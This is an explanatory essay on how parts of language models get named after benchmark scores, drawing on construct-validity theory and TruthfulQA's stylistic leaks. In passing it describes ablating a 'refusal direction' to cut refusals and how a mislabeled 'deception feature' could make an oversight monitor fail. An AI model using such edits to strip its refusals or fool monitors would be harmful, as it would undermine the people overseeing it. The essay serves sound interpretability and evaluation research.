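# Naming a Model Component After the Behavior Whose Score It Moves

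## How parts of a language model come to be named after scores

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does in terms of the numbers it learned in training, the numbers it computes on a given input, and the causal links among them. Much of this research concerns language models, the systems behind chatbots. Researchers often change a small part of a model, see a test score rise or fall, and name the part after what the test is meant to measure, calling it a "truthfulness direction" or a "reasoning feature". The name can be wrong even if the measurements are right, because the change may have affected the score for another reason. It may have made the answers long, put them in a format that the marking rule happens to favor, or made the model worse at everything.

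### The components

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes how probable each possible next token is. It turns every token into a vector, a list of often several thousand numbers, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026), a review of the field, describes the residual stream, the channel that carries the vectors, as a shared memory. Each layer takes information from the stream and adds its own contribution without overwriting what is already there. Because the contributions add up, a researcher can isolate what one part contributed and alter it while leaving the rest of the model in place. Any part that can be isolated and edited this way is a component, and the number or vector it produces on a given input is its activation.

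An attention head is a component that computes which earlier tokens in a text are relevant to the current one and copies information from them. Sawant and Krejčí give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt". A type of head that researchers call an induction head matches the second "Aunt" to the first, copies the word that followed it, and so makes "Sally" a likely next word.

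Besides attention heads, a language model has MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers, which process the vector at each position separately. These layers are made up of neurons, and each neuron's activation is a single number. Individual neurons are often poor candidates for naming because models represent far more concepts than they have neurons, which is called superposition, and a single neuron may respond to several unrelated things.

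This is why many names in the literature belong to directions instead. A vector of 4,000 numbers is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a direction is a line through that space. If h is the activation vector and d is a vector of length one along the line, the dot product h·d gives the activation's position along that line. A common way to find a direction is to average the activations over a set of true statements and over a set of false ones, then subtract one average from the other. The resulting direction usually involves thousands of neurons, each only slightly.

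A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool for finding directions in bulk. Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, explain how it works. Researchers train a second, smaller network to take in the model's activations and reproduce them as closely as it can. In between, the activations have to pass through a layer with many more units than the original has dimensions, and a penalty during training keeps nearly all of those units at zero. Each activation vector then comes out as a short sum:

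h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each unit in the wide layer is a feature, with a fixed direction, d, and an activation strength, f, which is zero on most inputs. The largest SAE that Anthropic trained on its model Claude 3 Sonnet in 2024 had around 34 million features.

Definitions of "feature" differ. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) defines features as directions in activation space that encode interpretable concepts, so a feature has a meaning by definition. Ronge and colleagues use the word for a unit in the SAE, whatever it responds to. Their usage is safer for anyone judging a name, because it leaves open whether the unit stands for anything a person would recognize.

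### The edits

Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs, so h becomes h + αd, where α sets the strength. With SAE features, researchers often hold the feature at a chosen value, which they call clamping. In an Anthropic experiment that Ronge and colleagues retell, the team clamped a "transit infrastructure" feature to five times its maximum activation and asked for the best way to get to the grocery store down the street. The unedited model's answer was to walk, but with the feature clamped, the answer was to walk across the bridge. Five times the maximum is well outside the feature's natural range (the values it takes on ordinary, unedited inputs), and a component may have effects at such values that it never has when the model runs normally.

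Ablation replaces a component's contribution with a fixed value, such as zero or its average over many texts. To ablate a direction with unit vector d, one subtracts the part of the activation h that lies along it, leaving h − (h·d)d.

Researchers can also copy in a value from another input, a technique called activation patching. Suppose a model completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris" and "The capital of Italy is" with "Rome". A researcher stores one component's activation from the French sentence and inserts it at the same place while the model processes the Italian one. If the answer changes to "Paris", the component carried information that distinguishes the two sentences. The inserted value is at least one that the component produces on a normal input, although the rest of the model is processing a different sentence. These techniques need no special equipment. Sawant and Krejčí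 point to TransformerLens, a free software library for storing, modifying, removing or replacing activations during a run.

### From a moving score to a name

Put together, the components and the edits support a standard piece of reasoning. It has four steps.

1. Choose a benchmark, that is, a fixed set of questions with a rule for marking the answers.
2. Search the model for components whose activations correlate with the score, or whose editing affects it.
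3. Edit one of these components and see the score move.
4. Name the component after the benchmark's subject.

A search by correlation often uses a probe, a simple classifier that researchers train on a layer's activations to predict, for example, whether a statement is true. Sawant and Krejčí liken probes to thermometers. A probe can detect that information is present at some depth of the network, but it can't show whether the model uses that information to produce its answer. The edit is meant to fill this gap. It establishes that a specific change, made at a specific strength, caused the score on a specific set of questions to move by a measured amount.

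When researchers name the part, they claim much more than the experiment showed, without running or measuring anything new. The experiment showed how a score changed when the part was altered. The name refers to the property the score was supposed to measure, and readers take it to describe what the part does when nobody is altering it.

An invented example shows how the score and the property come apart. A "truthfulness" benchmark has 100 questions and counts an answer as truthful if it contains no false statement. A team steers along some direction and gets these results:

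| Answers out of 100 | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| True statement | 45 | 36 |
| "I have no comment" | 5 | 24 |
| False statement | 50 | 40 |
| "Truthfulness" score | 50% | 60% |

The score has gone up by ten points, and the team has its truthfulness direction. But the model now gives nine fewer true answers than before. When it commits itself to an answer, it is right 45 times out of 95 before the edit and 36 times out of 76 after it, which is 47 percent both times. All the edit did was to make one phrase more common. (Researchers have met this pattern with a real truthfulness benchmark too.)

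Declining to answer can be part of being truthful, since a person who does not know should say so, but the team can't defend the name on that basis. If the edit had made the model more careful about what it does not know, "no comment" should have replaced mainly the false answers. It replaced 10 of the 50 false answers and 9 of the 45 true ones, which is one in five of each. Readers can see this only because the table counts the three kinds of answer separately, and a team that reported just the bottom row would miss it. Psychologists have long studied properties that they can reach only through a score. They call such a property a construct, and their theory of construct validity is about the evidence needed to infer the property from the score.

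### Wishful mnemonics

AI researchers gave their creations flattering names long before language models existed. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist, attacked the habit in *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, a paper published in April 1976 in the newsletter of a professional association for AI. According to a blog post of the same title (Paine, 2009), the paper ridicules three mistakes that McDermott admits to making himself. One is the "wishful mnemonic", a label in a program that records what the programmer would like the code to do.

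Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, quotes McDermott's central passage on programs and data structures with names like "UNDERSTAND" and "GOAL". McDermott writes that a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is "(until proven innocent) merely begging the question", and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". He suggested calling the loop "G0034" instead and seeing whether one could convince anybody that G0034 implements some part of understanding. The neutral label keeps the burden of proof on the researcher, because the name "UNDERSTAND" makes the case seem half made before anyone has looked at the code.

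Someone who names a direction in a language model has more evidence than McDermott's programmer, who could pick a name before the program had done anything, because an experiment has already moved a score. But the name usually comes from the title of the benchmark, and Mitchell points out that those titles are wishful too. Researchers name benchmarks after the skills they hope to test. One is called the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and others have "Question Answering" or "Reading Comprehension" in their titles. When programs overtook the human scores on such tests, headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Yet each test covered only a narrow version of its skill, and many let a program score well by exploiting statistical shortcuts. A component named after such a benchmark is therefore named for the skill researchers hoped to test, even if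 the test measured something narrower.

SAE features often get their names before anyone measures their effect on a score. There are too many features to study by hand, so researchers show a second language model some passages on which a feature is active and ask it for a short description. They then check how well that description predicts the feature's activation on other text. Ronge and colleagues stress that such a label is based only on activation, not on any influence the feature has on the model's behavior. Researchers use the score afterwards to confirm the label. In one Anthropic study, researchers increased the activation of a feature labeled "Neutrality and impartiality", and the model's bias score on the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering fell.

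That is better than a benchmark title alone, since two separate lines of evidence agree. The "no comment" problem could still apply, because every question in that benchmark includes an option like "cannot be determined", and a feature that merely pushed the model toward non-committal options could also lower the bias score.

### The howling radio

Even a perfect benchmark would only measure what happens when a component is edited, which can differ from what the component normally does. Richard Gregory, a psychologist who worked on perception, saw the same problem in brain research. In the 2006 interview *Gadgets and understanding the brain*, he asks the listener to imagine taking a part out of a radio. The radio might start to howl, but it doesn't follow that the part was "a suppressor for howling". An amplifier howls when some of its output leaks back into its input and is amplified again.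 The missing part could be an ordinary resistor that held a voltage at the right level, and nobody looking at the circuit diagram would say its job was to suppress howls.

Gregory criticized neurologists who see a symptom appear after the loss of part of the brain and conclude that the part had been preventing the symptom. Gregory says that a removal leaves "a modified total system", in which every surviving part works differently because its surroundings have changed. Gregory had made this argument decades earlier, at a meeting on cybernetics, and thought it applied to brain scans as well. It also applies directly to ablation in a language model. If removing an attention head lowers a reasoning score from 70 percent to 30, some of the reasoning may happen in that head, or later layers may simply be receiving a kind of input that never occurred in training. Steering has the same problem,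 just as turning up the wrong part of a radio can also make it howl.

In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording in effect ran Gregory's thought experiment on a real design. They took an exact simulation of the MOS 6502, the chip family behind the Apple I and the Atari game console, and treated three video games as its "behaviors": Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game would still start. Disabling any one of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the few hundred others stopped only one game when disabled. Under the naming step, a transistor that stopped only Donkey Kong would be called a Donkey Kong transistor.

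Jonas and Kording call this finding "grossly misleading", and they can judge it because engineers understand the chip completely. Its transistors carry out simple operations such as adding binary digits, and one game may need an operation that another does not. Jonas and Kording suggest that if they could have made the chip repeat a single mathematical operation, they might have learned something about that operation from the removals. A whole game uses too much of the chip at once. A benchmark has the same problem when the model must read a question, recall facts, choose a format and write an answer.

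Some components may still be accurately named. Gregory grants that it is broadly correct to place vision in one region of the brain and memory in another, and a language model may well contain parts that each do one recognizable thing. The radio and chip examples show only that an edit alone is weak evidence that a part does so. Ronge and colleagues use a stricter standard, taken from Freiesleben's 2026 definition. Under it, part of a model represents a concept only if the part becomes active when the concept occurs in the input and manipulating the part changes the concept's role in the prediction. A transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong would meet the second condition but presumably not the first, since it would also switch during the other games.

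### Where the names go

This matters more because the names are also used outside the papers that introduced them, without the methods and caveats. Mitchell argues that shorthand like "read" and "understand" misleads the public and the press, and can also shape how experts think about their own systems without their noticing. This answers the defense that experts know what the shorthand means, which could also be made for component names.

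A more practical worry about misnamed components is that people build on them. The invented direction that made "no comment" more common is an example. An engineer who knows it only as the truthfulness direction might build a monitor that measures it during conversations and displays the result as a gauge of honesty. Evasive answers could well be rated the most honest. A safety argument can go wrong in the same way. "The deception feature stayed inactive throughout testing, so the model was not deceiving anyone" is a sound inference if the feature tracks deception, but not if it tracks, say, the vocabulary of crime novels. Readers of the argument see the word "deception" but not the experiment behind the label. Ronge and colleagues add that, with millions of features labeled automatically, researchers rely heavily on steering to catch bad labels. In their own tests on the open model Llama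 3.1, steering was sensitive to the layer, the strength and the context.

Some researchers already treat their labels with caution. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), which studies how AI agents use software tools, offers its short feature labels as aids to reading the results, "not as definitive names for model circuits". *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability* (2026) describes a procedure that keeps a feature's original label only as a record of its origin. A language model then proposes a new name from the passages on which the feature is active. The new names often replaced broad genre labels with specific narrative operations, and the researchers discarded candidate features that responded mostly to formatting.

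Every SAE feature has a number, which is in a sense the kind of name McDermott proposed with "G0034". *Beyond the Black Box* identifies each feature by its model, SAE and index before giving any label. But few people can remember what feature 20,317 responds to, so the label ends up in the abstract.

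## Deciding what a name claims

Anyone who wants to replace the number with a word should first write down what they mean by it. For example, chat models decline some requests, such as requests for help with building a weapon. Researchers have found a direction associated with this behavior by comparing a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests. Adding the direction makes the model refuse more often, and ablating it makes the model refuse less often. The phrase "refusal direction" can be shorthand for that result, or it can mean that the model's own refusals depend on this direction, which would take much more evidence to show. Readers can't tell from the phrase alone which meaning is intended.

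### A ladder of claims

In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) distinguish four claims that naming a component after a behavior can imply: association, control, sufficiency and use. Many researchers also make a fifth claim, that the component represents the concept in the name.

| Claim | What "refusal direction" then asserts |
|---|---|
| Association | Activations lie further along the direction on requests that the model refuses than on requests that it answers. |
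| Control | Pushing activations along the direction makes the model refuse more often. |
| Sufficiency | The values that the direction takes on refused requests are enough to make the model refuse a request it would otherwise answer. |
| Use | When the model refuses without any editing, the refusal depends on the direction's value. |
| Representation | The direction stands for refusing, and not for something that usually accompanies it. |

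Researchers usually use a probe or compare averages to establish association. Che and Li ask them to repeat the comparison on inputs not used to find the component. To show control, researchers usually steer at a single strength. Che and Li ask what value the edit produced and how it compares with the component's natural range.

Sufficiency and use are claims about how the model normally runs, so Che and Li test them only with values that occur on unedited inputs. Neither claim implies the other. A component can be sufficient for a behavior that the model normally produces another way, just as a spare key can open a front door that everyone opens with a different key. The model can also use a component that can't produce the behavior on its own.

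Che and Li tried edits of this kind on a refusal direction. They set the direction at one token in one place in the model to its average value on requests that the model refuses, and refusals rose by 29 percentage points. (With 100 prompts, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 39.) Setting it at a single token to its average on requests that the model answers lowered refusals by only 6 points. Ablating the direction at every layer and every token lowered refusals by 45 points.

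A reader who knew only the 6 might conclude that the model hardly uses the direction, or, knowing only the 45, that the model can hardly refuse without it. Che and Li point out that an edit at one token reaches only one point in a computation that may span many tokens and layers. Ablating a direction everywhere is also a much bigger edit, with more room for side effects. Anyone who claims that a model uses a direction therefore needs to state where in the computation it does so.

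None of these edits alone can establish that the direction represents refusal. In *Position*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) sort interpretability claims using a scheme from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, which separates questions about what goes together, what happens after a change, and what would have happened in one particular case. On their account, a probe supports the claim that refusal is decodable from a layer, while an edit supports the claim that intervening there changes refusal under the tested conditions. The edit doesn't show that this is *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will hold for a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's refusals).

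Joshi and colleagues say that steering with a direction identifies it as a control handle. Saying that the model represents the concept adds the claim that the direction is also a variable in the model's own computation. To support that claim, they would want the direction to work on other kinds of data without disturbing unrelated behavior, and ideally to combine predictably with other edits.

The name also depends on which examples the researcher compared. If the honest answers in a data set are also more formal than the dishonest ones, a direction that separates the two groups fits "honesty" and "formality" equally well. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat the label as belonging to the direction and the contrasting examples together. The refusal direction has this problem because most of the requests that models refuse are harmful, and researchers disagree about whether the direction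 tracks refusal or harmfulness.

### Construct validity

The theory of construct validity began with a committee of the American Psychological Association, which tried from 1950 to 1954 to specify what developers should investigate before publishing a test. Two of its members, Cronbach and Meehl, explained the committee's main new idea in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955).

An employer who hires people with a block-handling test has an outside standard to check it against, which is whether high scorers do the job well, and need not care what the test measures. For a property such as anxiety, there is no outside standard that everyone would accept. Cronbach and Meehl imagine a test whose scores correlate .50 with how much students' palms sweat after hearing that they have failed a psychology exam. That correlation is enough to support a prediction about sweating. But anyone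 who says that the test measures proneness to anxiety has to consider rival explanations. The test might measure academic ambition, since ambitious students would also sweat over a failed exam. In that case the correlation should change if the threat is to the students' money instead of their grades.

Cronbach and Meehl then add imaginary results. Scores correlate .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and .68 with an existing anxiety scale. The scores hardly correlate with social class, career goals or values. These weak correlations matter as much as the others, because they make it fairly safe to reject academic ambition as an explanation of the scores.

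A component's activation corresponds to the test score, and its name corresponds to "proneness to anxiety". Editing the component adds a kind of evidence that is hard to get with people, though Cronbach and Meehl already include experimental intervention among the ways to check a test.

The example rests on Cronbach and Meehl's theory that a construct gets its meaning from the laws that connect it with other constructs and with things people can observe. They call this system of laws a nomological network. At least some of the laws must lead to predictions that observation could contradict, and the steps from construct to prediction must be public.

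An induction head helps a model continue "Aunt" with "Sally" when "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in the text. The name implies several things that researchers can check separately: a particular attention pattern, help from an earlier head that records which token came before which, and better predictions on text that repeats itself. When researchers know a direction only from its effect on one benchmark, they have only that effect to connect to its name.

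A network of predictions for the name "refusal direction" might include ones like these. The direction's activation is high when the model refuses in Spanish, even if researchers found the direction using English requests. It is also high when the model wrongly refuses a harmless question because of an alarming word, as in "how do I kill this process on my computer?" It stays low when the model merely apologizes for a mistake. Steering along the direction produces refusals in varied wording, not just more answers that begin with "I'm sorry".

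Researchers also need to accept roughly the same network, or they'll use the same name for different things. Cronbach and Meehl give the example of two psychologists who study aggressiveness. One means open assault on others, while the other includes repressed hostility, so the same evidence can convince one that a test measures aggressiveness and the other that it doesn't. Two laboratories could easily disagree about whether an answer that gives general advice but leaves out the dangerous details counts as a refusal. If they do, they mean different things by "refusal direction".

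Cronbach and Meehl preferred to set limits on how much of a test's variation reflects the trait it is named for, and did not expect a simple verdict of valid or invalid. Suppose that creativity, by definition, has nothing to do with knowledge, and that a creativity test correlates .40 with a test of arithmetic knowledge. Squaring the correlation gives the share of variation that the two tests have in common, so at least 16 percent of the reliable variation in the creativity scores reflects something other than creativity. If the test also correlates .60 with a laboratory puzzle that takes some creativity, then, tentatively, at least 36 percent does reflect creativity. The share that reflects creativity is therefore between 36 and 84 percent. This range is wide, but it is more informative than saying that the test "is valid".

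### Separating the subject from the format

In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) turned part of this theory into a procedure. They began by observing that every test is a "trait-method unit", a combination of the property of interest and a way of measuring it, such as a questionnaire or a rating by classmates. Both the property and the method can affect the score.

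Campbell and Fiske ask for convergent evidence, which shows that different methods of measuring the same property agree, and discriminant evidence, which shows that measures of different properties do not correlate strongly. Collecting both requires measuring at least two properties with at least two methods, and they found that psychologists had rarely collected both together.

The results were often embarrassing when they had. In 1934 data on schoolchildren, classmates' ratings of courtesy correlated .74 with their ratings of honesty, but only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The ratings had much more in common with each other than with the properties they were supposed to capture. In laboratory animals, hunger and thirst, both measured with an activity wheel, correlated .87, about as closely as either measure correlated with a repeat of itself. Hunger measured with the wheel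 correlated only .48 with hunger measured with a different apparatus.

Multiple choice is a method in this sense, and so is any rule for marking a language model's answers. Cronbach and Meehl mention a human case that resembles the "no comment" example. Scores on a test of how well people interpret data depended heavily on a tendency to answer "probably true" instead of "certainly true", whatever the question was about.

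Suppose a team finds a component, calls it a "truth" component and ablates it during four tests. Two of the tests ask which statements are true and two ask which of two words is longer. Each subject comes once as multiple choice and once with free answers. These are the (invented) changes in accuracy, in percentage points:

| | Multiple choice | Free answers |
|---|---|---|
| Truth questions | −12 | −1 |
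| "Which word is longer?" | −11 | 0 |

A team that ran only the top left test would report that the component accounts for 12 points of truthfulness. But the loss nearly disappears when the model answers the truth questions in its own words, so there is no convergent evidence. There is no discriminant evidence either, since scores on the multiple-choice questions fall almost as much when the questions are about word length as when they are about truth.

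Averaged across both subjects, accuracy falls by 11.5 points in multiple choice and 0.5 points in free answers, a difference of 11 points between formats. Averaged across both formats, it falls by 6.5 points on truth and 5.5 points on word length, a difference of 1 point between subjects. That 1-point difference is the same in each format, so even in multiple choice, accuracy falls only 1 point more on truth than on word length. If the −11 for word length in multiple choice and the −1 for truth in free answers were swapped, the four numbers would support the name.

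The free answers about word length don't change at all. They should get worse too if the name is right and stating which word is longer is a matter of truth. The component more likely has something to do with handling a list of options, such as matching an answer to its letter. The team would have to test a name based on that role too. Campbell and Fiske remark that one researcher's unwanted method effect can be what another researcher wants to study.

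The table is informative only if accuracy on free answers had room to fall. A model that gets 3 percent of them right cannot lose 12 points. Campbell and Fiske also warn that an unreliable measure can make the method look more important than it is, and careless marking of free answers could have that effect here. Their comparison carries over directly to this table, but their statistics don't, because their tables contain correlations across people and this one contains effects of an edit.

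### Four views of what a name means

On the most cautious view, the operational one, "refusal direction" means only "direction that moves this refusal score". In 1927 the physicist Percy Bridgman took a similar view of scientific concepts in general. Campbell and Fiske quote his view that a second set of operations gives us a second concept, and that strictly each set should have its own name.

Such a name makes no claim about what the component does elsewhere, so it cannot be wrong about that, and another laboratory can check the claim it does make by repeating the edit. It may be enough for an engineer who wants fewer needless refusals on a familiar kind of request. Bridgman's rule also gives the right result for the invented table. It would require separate names for the effects on multiple choice and on free answers, and the edit has almost no effect on free answers.

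But people want names so they can predict things they have not measured. Cronbach and Meehl make this point about school counselors, who have to predict behavior in situations where nobody knows the test's correlation. Engineers who deploy a model are in the same position. Readers will also take a name in its ordinary sense, whatever its author intends. Few researchers are content with a number in place of a name, though they should be if they really hold the operational view.

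On a realist view, the name must refer to something the model has. The psychologist Denny Borsboom defends a similar view of tests. According to *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (Freiesleben, 2026), he holds that a test measures a property only if the property exists and differences in it cause the differences in scores. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts a similar standard for mechanistic interpretability, requiring explanations to refer to real entities within the model.

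Realism is easier to defend for a language model than for a person, because researchers can examine the model's internals. Realism also makes sense of disagreement. Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe two teams that studied the same model on the same task and proposed incompatible mechanisms. For a realist, at least one team is wrong and there is more to find out, whereas on a strictly operational view each team has its own concept.

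The realist's demand is met only if the model has a variable for refusing and this direction is that variable. Both questions are open, and the direction's existence doesn't settle them, because any line through the space of activations exists. Freiesleben thinks that interpretability research has so far found mechanisms mainly for narrow things, such as the Golden Gate Bridge or addition, and is not convinced that it can yet do the same for something as broad as reasoning.

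Freiesleben prefers Cronbach and Meehl's network view for benchmarks, and the argument applies to components as well. If a construct's meaning lies in its relations to other constructs and to observations, researchers can test those relations without first settling whether a model "really" has reasoning or morality. Running one more benchmark on a model is also much easier than bringing people back for another test, so the networks could become far denser than those in psychology. The view also allows for incomplete knowledge, since researchers can start with a few connections for a name and add more as they find evidence.

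Borsboom objects that a network gives a word meaning without ensuring that the word refers to anything, and that hardly any terms in psychology have a network specific enough to pick out one construct. Freiesleben replies that the fault may lie in the thin networks psychologists have built. This is fair in principle, but psychology's record is not encouraging. In *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, Schimmack complains that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice, although the term "construct validity" is widely used, and that the validity of many popular measures is unknown as a result.

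The essay *Your Causal Variables Are Irreducibly Subjective* defends a fourth view, that such names always rest on human judgment. Its example is the claim that an attention head "causes the model to be truthful". Somebody has to decide what counts as truthful before using any causal method, and no causal method can make or check that decision. Slightly different definitions give different variables, so "helpfulness" is not the same variable as helpfulness that creates no legal liability for the company behind the model.

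The essay recommends that researchers describe the property in ordinary language, have a language model apply the description, check the results by hand and publish the whole labeling procedure, which it says is more valuable than the code. Che and Li did some of this in their main experiments. They sorted answers into six fixed categories and compared the automatic labels with two people's labels on 574 answers.

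Somebody has to choose the definition, but once a laboratory has fixed what it counts as a refusal, it can't choose whether ablating a direction makes refusals rarer. This view therefore works best as a condition on the other three views.

The difference between the views shows in what they allow a researcher to write about, say, direction 7:

| View | A sentence that it permits |
|---|---|
| Operational | "Ablating direction 7 lowered our refusal score by 45 points on these prompts." |
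| Network | "Direction 7 has passed four of the six tests that a refusal direction should pass. We have not run the other two." |
| Realist | "The model has a variable for refusing, direction 7 is that variable, and the model's refusals depend on it." |
| Human judgment | "Ablating direction 7 made fewer answers fit our published definition of a refusal, which three people applied to a sample of 100 answers." |

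The network view is the most useful of these for someone who has to choose a name now. It allows an informative name before the evidence is complete, and it shows which evidence is missing. The realist claim may turn out to be true, but a researcher can only establish it through tests like those in the network.

### Stating in advance what would refute the name

Under any of these views, it should be possible for a test to show that a name is wrong. Ayonrinde and Jaburi require a valid explanation to yield testable predictions. In practice, though, a disappointing result rarely forces anyone to give up a name. Cronbach and Meehl list three ways to interpret such a result: the test may not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction may be wrong, or the experiment may have tested the prediction poorly.

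The change of −1 on free answers for the invented truth component could mean that the component has nothing to do with truth, that the model handles truth separately in the two formats, or that the marking of free answers was too noisy to show an effect. A team that likes the component's name will tend to favor an explanation that lets it keep the name.

The remedy is to write down the test before running it, with the measure, the threshold, the data and the consequence for the name. For the truth component this might read:

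> We will keep the word "truth" only if, in both formats, ablating the component lowers accuracy on truth questions by at least 5 points, and by at least 5 points more than it lowers accuracy on word-length questions. We will use 1,000 new questions for each of the four tests. If either condition fails, we will go back to calling the component by its number.

The invented results fail both conditions. The loss on free answers about truth is only 1 point, and the gap between the subjects is 1 point in each format.

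The number of questions also matters. With 100 questions and an accuracy near 50 percent, chance in which questions the team picked typically shifts the result by about 5 points, as much as the threshold. With 1,000 questions, the typical shift is about 1.6 points.

A prediction about the refusal direction would also have to state where the edit takes place. If a team predicts only that "removing the direction reduces refusals substantially", the 45-point drop would confirm the prediction and the 6-point drop would seem to refute it. The team could still explain the smaller drop by saying that later parts of a model sometimes compensate for an edit to an earlier part. That explanation is reasonable, and Che and Li mention it for some of their own weak results, but it is much more convincing if the team named the place and the expected size of the drop beforehand.

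Researchers may change their minds about what a component does. The truth team, for example, could decide that it has found a component for choosing among options. Under Cronbach and Meehl's rule, the revised interpretation needs fresh data before publication, because a theory adjusted to fit one set of results will fit that set.

### How often papers state their assumptions

Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, looked at whether interpretability papers state the assumptions behind their causal claims, meaning the conditions that must hold for a measured effect to establish the claim. Activation patching, for instance, identifies the path a model normally uses, but only if the inserted value does not activate another path. Work on SAEs tends to assume that the dictionary lists the model's real features. When other researchers trained SAEs of different sizes on one model, about a third of the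 features in a larger dictionary had no counterpart in a smaller one.

Lin and Liu began with ten hand-selected papers, coded by one person. None had a section on such assumptions, although six discussed some of them. None contained a test that could have refuted the causal claim, although three had a partial one. Five treated a measure of fit or effect as if it established the cause, and three more did so in part. A measure of fit might be how much of the model's behavior a proposed mechanism reproduces.

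Two people then independently coded 30 papers and also found no section on assumptions in any of them. They judged that 19 of the papers used a measure of fit in place of an argument about causes, or 26 if their disagreements are settled the other way. One author later recoded 20 of the 30 papers and found this substitution in 16.

These numbers are weaker evidence than they seem. Lin and Liu say that the ten papers were not a random sample and cannot show how common the problem is. In the larger rounds, the coders saw only abstracts and basic details such as title and venue. Abstracts have no section on assumptions, so "none out of 30" was close to inevitable. The count of zero among the ten papers is more informative. The two coders also agreed poorly, scoring 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed assumptions and 0.43 on the substitution, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

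Still, Lin and Liu's proposed remedy doesn't depend on the exact counts. They want authors to state in the abstract whether they make a causal claim and, if so, how they support it. In the main text, authors should number their assumptions and, for each important one, test it, show how the conclusions would change without it, or state what finding would count against it. Lin and Liu accept that this could turn into boilerplate and want reviewers to watch for that.

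Joshi and colleagues ran a larger pilot study on wording, with 186 claims from 50 papers. A language model rated how strong each claim sounded and how strong the method behind it was. Seven models, including the first, then repeated the ratings. In 53.5 percent of the scorable claims, the wording allowed a stronger causal reading than the method supported. The figure falls to 47 percent if stock phrases such as "the circuit" count as harmless. The study measured how a reader might interpret a sentence, not what its author meant or whether the finding was right.

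Even the rating scheme in Joshi and colleagues' paper was hard to keep consistent. The paper's coding instructions put the verb "encodes" among the strongest claims a paper can make, but its checklist for other researchers gives "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association.

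## Checking what the score measures: truthfulness

A team that has written down what a name means can still be wrong about what the score measures, so the next step is to audit the benchmark. Truthfulness is a good property to practice on because researchers have named attention heads, directions and neurons after it, and many of them relied on one benchmark, TruthfulQA.

In 2021 Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans published TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people with a common misconception would get wrong. One asks what happens to someone who swallows watermelon seeds. The seeds pass through the digestive system and don't grow into watermelons. A model can answer in its own words, and a person or another language model marks the answer, or it can choose from answers the researchers supply. In both formats a model can score well for reasons that have little to do with truth.

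### Passing the test without seeing the questions

In 2025, Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja showed how to do well on the original multiple-choice version without seeing the questions. Each question had one correct answer and several wrong ones. If two options mean the same thing, such as "the song is about smoking weed" and "the song is about smoking marijuana", neither can be the only correct answer, so a test-taker can discard both. If five options predict disasters and the sixth predicts that nothing will happen, the sixth is usually right. A simple decision tree that combines these two tricks would in theory answer 79.6 percent of the questions correctly, compared with about 22 percent for random guessing. The version they built got about two thirds right.

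The benchmark's developers responded with a new version that offers only two answers, one correct and one that expresses the misconception. They matched the two in length and format where they could. They found that models scored similarly on the old and new versions, and concluded that models had probably not been using the tricks much.

The new version still has a leak. Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, took its 790 pairs of answers and computed six features of each answer:

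- whether it opens with a negation
- how many negations it contains
- how often it hedges, with words like "probably"
- how many words it has
- how long the words are on average
- how much it repeats words

They gave these numbers to a logistic regression, a classifier that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results. The classifier was never given the questions, but it correctly labeled 68.9 percent of the answers as true or false, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

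Most of the signal comes from negation. About 25 percent of the true answers begin with a negation, compared with 6 percent of the false ones. The word "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and no false ones. Without the two negation features, the classifier's accuracy drops to 58.2 percent.

Namjoo and colleagues point out that a negative answer is often the right one when the question is about a myth, so the many "Nothing happens" answers in TruthfulQA are not a mistake. But they create a problem for naming a component. Suppose steering along some direction makes a model more inclined to contradict whatever a question assumes. The model's TruthfulQA score would go up, and "denial direction" would explain the result as well as "truth direction".

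A language model can extract more information from the answers than six features capture. Namjoo and colleagues cite an experiment in which other researchers trained a small model on the answers alone and reached 83 percent on the redesigned benchmark. This score is harder to interpret, because a model that has learned some biology can reject "watermelons grow in your stomach" without seeing the question.

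Other benchmarks have worse leaks. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognize hallucinations, which are plausible statements made up by a model. In its question-answering part, the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the accurate ones 2.3. Given one answer of each kind, the six-feature classifier ranks them correctly about 97 percent of the time. A later benchmark, HaluBench, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 test examples from HaluEval, so it has the same leak.

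None of this shows that any particular component responds to style, but a further experiment by Namjoo and colleagues comes closer. They trained probes on the internal vectors of nine models to separate true from false TruthfulQA answers, then tested the probes on 131 new pairs with the style reversed. In these pairs the false answer opens with a negation and hedges, while the true answer is short and unhedged. (One false answer, about ostriches, begins with "Never" but still claims that they bury their heads.) A probe on Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model, picked the true answer in only 26.7 percent of these pairs, far below the 50 percent expected by chance. On new pairs written without regard to style, it picked the true answer 63.4 percent of the time. Many teams would have called this probe's direction a truth direction, although the probe picked the false answer in most pairs when the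 style was reversed.

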